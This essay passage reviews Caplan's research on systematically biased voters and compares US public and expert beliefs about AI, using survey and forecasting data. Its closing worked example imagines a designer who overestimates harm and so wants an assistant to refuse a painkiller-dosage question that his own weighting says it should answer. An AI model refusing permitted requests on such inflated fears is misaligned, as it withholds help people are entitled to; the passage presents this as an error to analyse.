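OpenAI's model is closer to neutral than those of Google, Anthropic and Meta, although it would be the furthest to the left if the politics of a company's donors determined the politics of its model. The figure for xAI means little because its staff gave only $1,641 in total, and the figures for Google and Meta include employees who don't work on AI. Still, four of the five models lean the same way as the donors. This pattern could come from a culture common to the whole industry, the text that all these models learn from, or the preferences of the people who rate their answers. Five companies are too few to separate these causes.

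Staff may also share a more specific outlook that party labels don't capture. Transformer suggests that effective altruism may partly explain the number and size of the donations from Anthropic and OpenAI staff. Members of this movement try to put their money and effort where they expect to do the most good, and many have gone to work on AI because they think it is both important and dangerous.

The candidates whom Anthropic's staff favoured also received money from employees of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (Transformer's main donor), and AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research. In several public threads on LessWrong, an online forum popular in these circles, users urged readers to support particular candidates. A company that hired from these organisations would not necessarily gain a different point of view.

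A user whose father has just died in a local hospice might ask a model where to donate $500. The model could help her choose a gift to the hospice, or it could point out that the same money might save more lives if spent on malaria nets abroad. Both answers could be accurate and kind. People used to comparing charities by lives saved might think the second more helpful, while many hospice nurses would probably find it tactless. No study shows that AI company staff who compare charities this way have made a model more likely to mention the nets. A model that often mentioned them might have learned to do so from the many web pages that make the same comparison.

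## Caplan's evidence that voters err in the same direction

Many economists and political scientists think that most voters know little about policy but that this does little harm, because voters' mistakes cancel out. Suppose that 30% of voters are informed and prefer the better of two options by 60% to 40%. The other 70% guess, so they split evenly. The better option gets (0.30 × 60) + (0.70 × 50), or 53% of the vote, and wins. An electorate made up mostly of guessers therefore makes the same choice as its informed minority, a result political scientists call the miracle of aggregation.

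The miracle of aggregation depends on uninformed voters guessing at random. If they share a misconception that makes them prefer the worse option by 55% to 45%, the better option gets (0.30 × 60) + (0.70 × 45), or 49.5% of the vote, and loses.

In his essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan argues that voters' mistakes about economics lean in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. He published it in 2006 on Cato Unbound, a website of the libertarian Cato Institute, where three critics replied to him. He thinks that voters' mistakes probably do cancel out on plenty of other subjects.

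Caplan needs a benchmark to show that voters are wrong. For some beliefs, he can use a known fact. In one survey, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and only 14% named Social Security, which actually is one of the largest. Other beliefs, such as those about how immigration affects the economy, can't be checked by looking up a figure, so Caplan compares the public's views with those of economists.

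### The 1996 survey

In the summer of 1996, the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University ran the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. Interviewers telephoned 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists. All the economists had doctorates, worked full-time in the field and specialised in domestic policy. Caplan (2001) points out in *What Makes People Think like Economists?* that surveys rarely ask both groups the same questions.

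Caplan concluded that the public has four biases: anti-market, anti-foreign, make-work and pessimistic (Steelman 2016, *Why Do Economists and the Public Disagree?*). People with the anti-market bias underestimate how well markets work, and those with the anti-foreign bias underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners. Make-work bias leads people to see saving labour only as a loss of jobs, though it also frees workers to produce something else. Pessimistic bias leads them to think the economy is doing worse than it is.

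The table gives one question for each bias. The first three rows show whether respondents thought a problem was a reason the economy was not doing better (0 = not a reason, 1 = minor reason, 2 = major reason). The last row shows whether they expected living standards to fall (0) or rise (2) over the next five years.

| Bias | Question | Public's average | Economists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-market | Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
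| Anti-foreign | There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Make-work | Companies are downsizing | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| Pessimistic | The average American's standard of living | 0.93 | 1.44 |

Among the public, 47% called immigration a major reason for the economy's troubles, while 80% of the economists said it was no reason at all. But the two groups were almost equally worried about poor education and job training, and they gave almost identical answers about how much a president can do to improve the economy. Economists were more worried than the public about slow productivity growth.

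### Whether economists are a fair benchmark

The economists in the survey had much higher incomes than the public and felt more secure in their jobs, which might explain their optimism. Caplan therefore used regression to estimate how economists differ from other people with the same income, job security, income growth, education, age, sex, race, party and ideology. A statistically significant difference remained on 31 of the 37 questions. For example, one question was whether oil companies' pursuit of profit or supply and demand was more responsible for a recent rise in petrol prices. After these adjustments, 81% of economists chose supply and demand, compared with 23% of the public.

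Caplan found little evidence that economists hold their opinions because they are wealthy. If they did, rich people without economic training should share those opinions. But when he held education constant, income mattered on only four of the questions that divided economists from the public, and on three of those, richer people agreed with economists less. People with secure jobs and rising incomes did think more like economists, so personal circumstances have some influence.

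Conservative politics is an even less likely explanation for the gap between economists and the public, since 38% of the economists were Democrats and 20% were Republicans. Caplan (2002) reports in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* that adjusting for party and ideology slightly widened the gap. Among people with postgraduate education, however, higher income and conservative views both predicted agreement with economists.

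These controls show that economists would still disagree with the public if the two groups had similar lives and politics. They can't show that the economists are right, because economists could also share a mistake they learned in graduate school. In the Cato Unbound exchange, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected that a degree certifies only that a person has absorbed what the faculty believe. He added that American economists were much less favourable to markets from the 1930s to the 1970s. Caplan replied that the whole population was less favourable then, and that economists were probably still more favourable than the public, though he conceded that good data are lacking.

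Caplan presumes that economists are right when they agree, and leaves it to dissenters to show otherwise. In *Reply to My Critics* (Caplan, 2008), he applies the same rule to himself, since most economists disagree with him about whether voters are rational. He also limits his claim to fairly easy questions on which experts agree, such as whether capping the price of petrol causes shortages. This restriction is sensible, and it limits how far his evidence supports trusting other experts. Other specialists should be presumed right only on questions where they have relevant knowledge and agree to a similar degree.

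### Rational irrationality

Economists usually explain voters' mistakes by rational ignorance, the idea that learning about policy isn't worth a voter's time because one vote rarely changes the result. Caplan thinks this explains why people know little, but not why they state opinions confidently instead of saying they don't know, why they favour the same false beliefs, or why they get angry when contradicted.

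Caplan calls his alternative theory rational irrationality. In this theory, people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and blaming foreigners for economic trouble is more pleasant than blaming oneself. People lower their intellectual standards to protect the beliefs they enjoy when being wrong would do them little harm, and raise those standards again when mistakes would hurt them more.

Suppose a woman pays $500 more for a domestic car because she distrusts foreign goods. She also votes for a tariff that would cost every household $500, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The expected cost of that vote to her household is $500 divided by 10 million, or a two-hundredth of a cent. She has a good reason to check her belief before buying a car, but almost none before voting. Yet if enough people vote as she does, every household pays the $500. Caplan compares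 this to air pollution, where each person's contribution is too small to notice but the total can be very harmful.

Caplan thinks that most voters support whatever they believe is best for society. In a separate paper, he concludes that public-spirited voters with biased economic beliefs are more likely to cause severe political failures than selfish voters with accurate expectations. Selfish voters would at least oppose a policy they knew was ruinous, to protect themselves.

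Stephen Bennett and Friedman criticized the theory in a symposium in the journal Critical Review, and Caplan replied. They argue that the theory is incoherent because nobody can hold an opinion while thinking it false. In their view, most people have never heard the economists' arguments, and the 1996 survey shows only that the public and economists gave different answers.

Caplan answers that there are many cases between a deliberate choice and a pure accident. A drunk driver doesn't choose to crash, but he chose to drink and then to drive, and tougher penalties would make him less likely to drive drunk. Similarly, a person can refuse to listen to criticism, or accept the first appealing idea she comes across, without telling herself that the idea is false. This answers the objection that the theory is incoherent, but it doesn't show that most voters' mistakes come about in this way.

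Ignorance can also produce errors that lean in one direction. Steelman cites William Poole, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, on why people oppose trade. When a factory closes because of foreign competition, everyone can see the lost jobs, but shoppers seldom notice that trade has made their purchases slightly cheaper. People who reason honestly from what they see would still underestimate the benefits of trade.

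In the opening example, the worse option gets 50.5% of the vote whether the voters who lean towards it are irrational or badly informed. The remedy depends on which they are. Clear information should help people who have never heard the other side, but it may do little for people who enjoy their mistaken beliefs.

### What later surveys found

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) suggests that simply stating expert opinion does little to change the public's views. The study compared how up to 41 economists at leading universities and representative samples of about 1,000 American households responded to 19 statements about policy. On average, the share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of the public by 35 percentage points. The gap was still 30 points between the economists and Democrats with at least moderate trust in markets,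 a group chosen because its politics resembled the economists'.

| Statement | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% |
| Americans are better off on average because of the North American trade agreement, NAFTA | 46% | 95% |
| Most students would be better off with school vouchers | 56% | 51% |

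The gap tended to be largest where economists agreed most with one another. Sapienza and Zingales then told some respondents that nearly all experts held a certain view. Support rose from 23% to 26% for the carbon tax statement and from 46% to 51% for the NAFTA statement. But the share who believed that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42% after respondents heard that experts believed it.

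Follow-up questions about the carbon tax suggest that this result could reflect distrust of the government rather than the stubbornness that Caplan describes. Most respondents already knew that car standards would make cars more expensive. Sapienza and Zingales asked those who preferred the standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut other taxes by as much as the fuel tax cost them. Only 17% said yes, and 51% of the rest did not trust the government to return the money. Economists were assuming that the money could go back to taxpayers, but their training gives them no special authority on that political question.

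Some of the 35 points also come from economists who did not take a side. Two-thirds of the public agreed that chief executives are overpaid, compared with 39% of economists, but only about 9% of economists disagreed, and the rest were uncertain or had no opinion. A newer comparison, Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, guards against this by counting how many people have an opinion separately from how many agree.

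People may also misunderstand who is responsible for what. This matters because voters who can't judge policies might still judge results and vote out politicians who deliver bad ones. Caplan, Crampton and colleagues (2013), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Political Influence*, tested this defence of democracy by asking the public and political experts how much different political actors influence different outcomes. They found frequent and large biases, with the public generally overestimating influence. A voter who blames the president for a bad local school may vote against the president and leave the school board in office.

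### How large the gap is

Donald Wittman, an economist who defends the rationality of voters, accepts that the public's average beliefs differ from those of economists. But he thinks this should worry us only when the two groups favour opposite sides. If both think something is a problem, he thinks it matters little that one group considers it a bigger problem.

Caplan uses a hypothetical example to show how this test can miss a difference. Suppose a policy can take any value from 0 to 100. Economists' preferences are spread evenly from 30 to 80, and the public's from 40 to 100. A survey lets people choose only 0 or 100, so they pick whichever is nearer. Three-fifths of economists and five-sixths of the public choose 100, so the two groups seem to agree. But the middle economist wants 55 and the middle member of the public wants 70. If politicians adopt the public's middle preference, the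 policy will be 15 points higher than the middle economist wants.

He also compared the gap with ordinary political disagreement. After adjusting for other characteristics, economists and the public differed by an average of 0.52 on the survey's 0-to-2 scale. Among the public, very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans differed by only 0.30.

Part of that 0.52 may reflect a general habit of rating problems as serious. Paul Quirk, another critic in the symposium, noticed that the public rates almost every proposed cause of economic trouble as more important than economists do. Across the survey's 18 causes, Caplan's figures give an average rating of 1.40 for the public and 0.75 for economists, a difference of 0.65. The gap on immigration is 1.02, so this habit could account for well over half of it. Both groups also ranked immigration near the bottom of the list. The habit would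 explain less of the 1.37 gap on foreign aid, which the public ranked seventh and economists ranked last.

Caplan grants that Quirk may have found something, but replies that people who think conditions are worse than they are will demand more drastic action. His reply is plausible for a single problem that dominates an election. It is less clear what voters will demand if they think eighteen problems are all serious, since a government can't act drastically on all of them.

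Roderick Kiewiet and Andrea Mattozzi doubted that Americans oppose free trade at all. The public rated trade agreements about 1.3 on average on the survey's scale, on the favourable side of neutral. Caplan points to other answers from the same people. 68% saw companies sending jobs overseas as a major problem, and 54% thought that trade agreements had cost the United States jobs. The pattern has lasted. Steelman cites a 2016 Gallup poll in which 58% of Americans saw trade mainly as an opportunity for growth, yet supporters of higher taxes on Chinese goods outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. People seem to like trade in general but dislike many of its consequences, so the result of a vote on trade could depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

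Kiewiet and Mattozzi add that the public never hears about most trade barriers, such as duties on a dye called carbazole violet pigment 23. Caplan agrees that lobbyists settle such details, but thinks they can do so only because the public favours protection in general. In the 2006 exchange, the philosopher Loren Lomasky made the related point that Americans choose politicians, not policies, in federal elections. Full-time legislators can therefore soften the effect of popular mistakes. If people voted directly on how an AI system should behave, there would be no legislators to do this.

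Wittman also objects that false economic beliefs may only be a cover for dislike. Someone who dislikes immigrants may say they harm the economy because that sounds more respectable. If so, correcting the economic belief would not change how that person votes.

Caplan tested this with data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. People further to the right wanted less immigration. When he added people's beliefs about how immigration affects economic growth to the analysis, those beliefs predicted their policy views much better than ideology did. He writes that ideology was then no longer statistically significant, but according to his footnote, its estimated effect fell by only about a third and was still more than three times its standard error, which is significant by the usual test. The comparison also uses left-right ideology as a stand-in for values, and it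 can't rule out that dislike of immigrants caused the economic beliefs.

An experiment on the minimum wage supports Caplan better. In 1996, Gallup asked half of a sample whether they favoured a higher minimum wage, and 81% did. It asked the other half whether they would favour it if it meant fewer jobs for low-paid workers, and 40% did. The pollsters varied what people were asked to assume about the facts, so prior dislike of some group can't explain the difference.

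### Men, graduates and the demographic objection

Caplan also examined which members of the public think like economists. Education was among the strongest predictors. Each step up a seven-level education scale had about 9% of the effect of a doctorate in economics. Men were closer to economists than women by about 16% of that effect. These estimates come from a model that also controlled for job security and income growth. After Caplan controlled for other characteristics, Black respondents were slightly closer to economists than white respondents on seven questions and further away on two.

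The question about high taxes shows the size of these effects. With other variables held at their averages, an estimated 62% of the public called high taxes a major reason the economy was not doing better, compared with 40% of economists, 44% of people with postgraduate education, and 65% of women.

Partly because of these findings, Caplan suggested giving university graduates an extra vote, as Mill had. Estlund raised the demographic objection in the Cato Unbound exchange. Caplan replied that he had controlled for race, sex and income, though not for religion. He added that economists disagree with rich white men almost as much as with everyone else.

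Caplan's evidence gives epistocrats a better answer than they usually have to Ingham and Wiens, who argued that nobody knows whether the traits that accompany education cancel its benefits. On the economic questions in this survey, graduates, with all their other traits, come closer to the benchmark than other people do. If the benchmark is right, those traits have not cancelled the benefit of education on these questions. Somebody who accepts economists as judges therefore has evidence that an electorate with more graduates would make fewer economic mistakes.

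Caplan's results don't answer the complaint about fairness, since his plan would still give more power to people who already have advantages. The results also don't cover moral judgement. Estlund imagined extending an exam for voters to questions such as when a country should risk soldiers' lives abroad, or how much liberty it should give up to protect traditional families. Economists may know best how to slow inflation without knowing whether slowing it is worth the loss of jobs. Caplan replied that educated people are also more tolerant, and would probably have granted equal rights to non-white Americans years earlier. That is evidence about one moral question, and Estlund answered that it would still be reasonable to suspect some unmeasured trait.

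He also questioned what a low score proves. Most parents would do badly in a test on nutrition, medicines and child development, but he did not conclude that they do a bad job. But parents can learn from how their own child responds, while voters get much weaker feedback from a tariff.

The result for men is harder to interpret. The difference may reflect knowledge, if women have had less exposure to economics. But 95% of the economists in the survey were men, so the benchmark may include a male point of view, and men may score better partly because men set the standard. Caplan's control for sex shows that male economists still differ from other men, but not what a profession with more women would have concluded. Only about a dozen of the 250 economists were women, too few to reliably detect whether they disagreed with their male colleagues.

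## How public beliefs about AI compare with voter errors in economics

Caplan could compare voters with economists because both groups had answered the same questions in one survey. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, makes a similar comparison for AI. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel it recruits through randomly chosen home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Pew had no reliable profile of all AI experts to weight these answers against, so the results describe only the experts who replied.

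### Fear of job losses

The nearest counterpart to make-work bias is the fear that AI will destroy jobs. In the 2024 survey, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. But "fewer jobs" was also the experts' most common answer. A third of them expected little difference and 19% expected more jobs, so there was no expert consensus to show that the public was wrong.

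Whether the public or experts expect more job losses also depends on the occupation. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 73% of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% of each expected fewer for journalists. The public was more likely than experts to expect losses for teachers (43% against 31%), while experts were more likely to expect them for lawyers (38% against 23%) and truck drivers (62% against 33%).

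For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed groups that included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Each group forecast the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. They also forecast it for a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts.

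| | 2030 | 2050 | 2050 with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The public is slightly more optimistic than the economists here. Rapid progress lowers its 2050 forecast by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for economists and 6 for AI experts.

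The two surveys are hard to reconcile completely. Karger and colleagues gave everyone background information and past figures, and recruited the public through an online research platform. The participation rate also differs from the number of jobs, because it falls as the population ages and doesn't fall when people who lose their jobs keep looking for work. But many people who tell a pollster that AI will mean fewer jobs may expect only a modest decline.

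The outcomes in 2030 would show whose forecast was closest, but not how much of any change was due to AI. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI.

The public's support for a job guarantee looks more like make-work bias. Under this policy, the government would fund a job paying at least $15 an hour for any adult who wanted one. In the survey, 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists supported it, the largest gap for any of the six policies. Yet the economists predicted that it would raise labour force participation more than any of the other five. They evidently think its drawbacks outweigh this gain, but a supporter could accept their forecast and still want the guarantee.

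### Distrust of AI companies

The public distrusts AI companies only slightly more than experts do, which suggests it has little anti-market bias about AI. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

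Experts' confidence in companies differed by type of employer. About 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, almost exactly the same share as among the public, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Experts in both sectors had similar confidence in the government, so those at companies were not simply more trusting people. They may know about precautions that outsiders never see. They may also be reluctant to think badly of their employers, or may have joined the industry because they already trusted it.

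Showing that the public is wrong would require a record of what the companies had done and a standard of responsible conduct that both sides accepted. As it stands, anyone who calls the public biased on this question must also call the university experts biased.

The gap was wider on a question about training data. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (people who research or develop AI) whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the explicit consent of the copyright holders. Only 4% of the public were in favour, compared with 31% of practitioners. Most practitioners (64%) were against it.

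Loakman and Lin recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, so their figures may not hold for AI practitioners or the public as a whole. They suggest that practitioners have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data could speed up their research and advance their careers. Members of the public can have an interest too if they fear that a model trained on their work will replace them. A novelist who learned exactly how training works could still object to a company using her books without asking.

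### Rivalry with foreign AI

The evidence is thinnest for a counterpart to anti-foreign bias. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults how important it was for their country to lead in AI, and whether the United States or China was more advanced, but it did not ask experts the same questions. Tests of the two countries' models could help settle which is ahead, but not how much being ahead matters, because that depends partly on what a person thinks the leading country would do with its advantage.

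To find Caplan's anti-foreign bias in opinions about AI, researchers would have to show that people underrate what they gain from foreign models or overrate the dangers. Some experts also think in terms of national rivalry, so if that is a bias, it is not limited to the public. An expert at a nonprofit organisation, interviewed for Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, wanted some guardrails but feared that too much regulation would leave the country behind. Loakman and Lin similarly note that a consent rule could put companies at a disadvantage against competitors in places with looser copyright law.

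### General pessimism

Experts and the public also differed widely in the 2024 survey on whether AI would be good for the country. Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. Among the public, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one.

Caplan checked whether economists' opinions merely reflected their sex, income and politics. The published figures on AI allow a rougher check. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's. Working for a company makes even less difference, since 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts were positive.

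The rest of the gap could come from differences in knowledge, from university researchers also having careers to protect, or from people who expect AI to do harm tending to stay out of the field.

The two groups may also have been thinking about different people. When McClain and colleagues asked how AI would affect respondents personally, 76% of experts expected to benefit, while 43% of the public expected harm and only 24% expected a benefit. A machine-learning researcher and a call-centre worker could give opposite answers and both be right. In Caplan's survey, by contrast, economists and the public disagreed about one thing, the average American's standard of living.

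Quirk attributes part of the gap Caplan found between economists and the public to the public's general habit of rating problems as serious. That explanation fits opinion about AI less well. 61% of experts expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50% of the public, and 70% of experts were highly worried that it would give people inaccurate information, compared with 66% of the public. Both groups were equally worried about biased decisions.

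Greater use of AI has not obviously made Americans more hopeful about it. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Only 16% expected AI's effect on society to be positive, while 40% expected it to be negative (Good Faith Media, *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*, 2026).

A different 2026 survey found a much smaller gap. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its April and May 2026 survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Compared with the 2024 figures, the experts' share is similar and the public's is more than twice as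 high. Most of the panel's public members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may be better informed about AI than other people, or just more interested in it.

The superforecasters were the most optimistic group, at 69.8%. The institute chose them for the accuracy of their past predictions on other subjects, and most have no obvious stake in AI. Their optimism counts against the idea that experts are hopeful only because AI pays their salaries, but it does not show that the optimists are right. The question covers 20 years, and people who agreed about every event in that time could still disagree about whether the result was good. For example, someone might expect faster economic growth and more loneliness, and judge the overall effect negative.

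### Facts, forecasts and priorities

Some of these disagreements are about things anyone can check now, some are about the future, and some are about what is important. The table gives at least one example of each. The first and last rows come from the 2024 survey. The others come from reports on the forecasting panel, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

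| Kind of question | Question | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Would today's AI do better than people at driving passengers? | 19% yes | 51% yes |
| Forecast | When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time? | 2037 | 2030 |
| Forecast | How much capacity will very large data centres have in 2030? | 83 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts |
| Forecast | How likely is a major AI-driven harm by 2050? | 35% | 62% |
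| Priority | Are you highly worried that AI will reduce connection between people? | 57% yes | 37% yes |

Researchers could settle much of the question about driving by comparing the crash records of human and automated drivers on similar roads. But the experts were almost evenly split, so the public's disagreement with them was not enough to show that the public was mistaken. If the experts who said yes were right, the public was underestimating what AI could already do, which would help explain why so few people expected truck-driving jobs to decline.

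On resource use, the public and the experts both expected the capacity of very large data centres to more than double by 2030, from 36 gigawatts in 2024. The public's forecast was a little lower than the experts', so it shows no sign of exaggeration. The forecast question did not cover how much electricity or water a chatbot uses for one answer. The public might be as wrong about that as it is about foreign aid, and engineers could correct the mistake with a measurement.

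The public's forecast for software tasks already looks too slow. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Less than three weeks later, on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for December. Two more doublings would take the figure well past eight hours, so the experts' date of 2030 may be too late as well.

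According to a summary of early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than experts in roughly 70% of comparable forecasts. The differences were especially clear for science, mathematics and self-driving vehicles. This lower expectation is the best candidate for a systematic public bias about AI, but people who underestimate AI could want too few precautions as easily as too many.

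Whether the public or experts see more danger in AI depends on the question. In the forecasting panel, the public gave a much lower probability than experts did to an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In the 2024 survey, however, 35% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also describes a study in which American voters considered large-scale risks from AI more likely and more serious than experts did.

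Wording may explain part of this. A person who counts unemployment or loneliness as major harm could answer yes in the 2024 survey and still doubt that AI will black out a power grid. The surveys also reached different experts, nearly two years apart. Together, the surveys don't support a general claim that the public exaggerates the dangers of AI.

The gap over human connection seems to reflect different priorities. On the 2026 panel, 66.7% of the public and 68.4% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the two groups in the 2024 survey had similar expectations, the public was more worried about a loss that both groups expected. Teaching people how chatbots work would not close that gap, because neither group is necessarily missing information.

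### Why AI experts are a weaker benchmark than economists

Caplan's presumption in favour of experts depends on the experts agreeing, and AI experts often don't. Karger and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI progress would be slow up to 2030. A quarter of the AI experts said 16.5% or less, and another quarter said 60% or more. Across the whole survey, answers differed more within groups than between them.

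In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were also far less extreme than AI lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. A member of the public who wanted to defer to the experts would have to choose which of them to believe.

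AI experts may also lack relevant knowledge, since someone who presents a paper on image recognition has not necessarily studied labour markets. If AI progresses rapidly, economists forecast 6% unemployment in 2050 and AI experts forecast 8%. Economists are probably the more natural benchmark on that question, although they know less about what AI systems will be able to do.

Experts have also consistently underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

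This result is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, but the set contained only 15. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the four previous leaders had each solved one problem, and three different ones in total. However, the institute had already found the same tendency in a study from September 2025, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. An average of many experts' forecasts would also have underestimated that progress.

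The experts expected too little progress, but the public usually expected even less. In an earlier forecasting tournament on long-term risks, experts and superforecasters did substantially better than educated members of the public on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Those questions covered AI and other subjects, such as climate technology. Experts still seem better than the public at predicting what models will be able to do, but a company that planned its safeguards around their median forecast could be unprepared for faster progress.

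Some of the panel's questions also measure what experts expect panel members to believe in the future. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which the panel defines as affordable AI able to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast therefore depends on how panel members will judge the evidence as well as on the technology. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after readers found an error involving a question of this type.

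### Whether people think AI is conscious

People who believe that today's chatbots have feelings might demand protections for them or trust them too much. To test for this belief, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers the same questions in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

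Half of the public put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 5% or less, and half of the researchers put it at 1% or less. The averages were higher, at about 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave much higher figures. For 2100, the median was 60% among the public and 70% among researchers. The public also gave a higher chance than researchers did that AI would never have subjective experience (25% against 10%). On these figures, the typical American doubted that any current AI system had subjective experience, and was if anything more sceptical than researchers about the long run.

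Opinion may have changed since the survey, as chatbots have become more capable and more people use them. Even a wider gap between the two groups would not have shown that the public was wrong, because there is no agreed test for subjective experience. AI researchers know how the systems work, but that doesn't make them authorities on consciousness, and both groups also wanted to hear from neuroscientists and psychologists. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that his company's language model was sentient, and most of his profession dismissed the claim.

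The two groups disagreed more about what AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that a system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such task for which a majority of researchers thought the same. A person who holds the public's view and then meets a model that seems to be a good therapist could conclude either that therapy doesn't require feelings or that the model has them. The share of people who think AI is conscious could therefore rise quickly without any new evidence about consciousness.

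The public and researchers also disagreed about what developers should do. More of the public (41%) than of researchers (17%) agreed that developers should never choose to build systems with subjective experience. A person's answer to this question need not depend on how likely they think it is that such systems will ever exist.

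## Whether mistakes about facts become mistakes about values

Caplan's surveys show that voters make mistakes about the economy. Deciding how an AI system should behave is partly a moral matter, so a defender of the companies must also show either that people's factual mistakes lead them to choose worse rules, or that people also make mistakes about what matters and that those mistakes lean in one direction. There is some good evidence for the first claim and very little for the second.

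Estlund raised this problem against Caplan by imagining an exam for voters that included moral questions. He wrote that "it is the whole test that matters", and suspected that his "morally wise mother" might beat the economists overall. Caplan called this Estlund's most important objection.

### One request in three steps

Suppose someone without an account asks an assistant how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. She may have also taken a cold remedy and fear she has doubled her dose, or she may be planning to harm herself. The assistant can't tell which. It could state the limit, with the warning signs and a helpline number, or decline and refer her to a pharmacist.

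Each of the three steps that Steingrüber and Baum distinguish has a part here that researchers could check and a part that they couldn't.

| Step | What researchers could check | What measurement can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the reasons | Whether answering prevents accidental poisonings, whether it helps anyone to poison themselves on purpose, and what the law requires | Whether adults have a claim to know about their own medicines, apart from any good it does them |
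| Weigh them | How many poisonings of each kind an answer prevents or causes | How bad one kind is compared with the other, and how much the claim to know should count |
| Combine them | Whether the verdict follows from the weights | Whether to add the reasons up at all, or let one of them overrule the rest |

To see how a factual mistake can change the verdict, suppose that for every 100,000 requests, answering prevents 40 accidental poisonings and leads to 2 additional deliberate ones. A designer counts each deliberate poisoning as heavily as five accidental ones, because the assistant would have played a part in it. She values respecting the askers' claim to the information as much as preventing 10 accidental poisonings. Her total is 40 + 10 − (5 × 2) = 40, which is above zero, so the assistant should answer.

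A colleague with the same values believes that answering leads to 15 deliberate poisonings. His total is 40 + 10 − (5 × 15), or −25, so he wants the assistant to refuse. He has chosen the wrong rule by his own standards, and the correct figure would change his mind. If he had made a smaller mistake and guessed 9, his total would have been 5 and he would still have wanted the assistant to answer.

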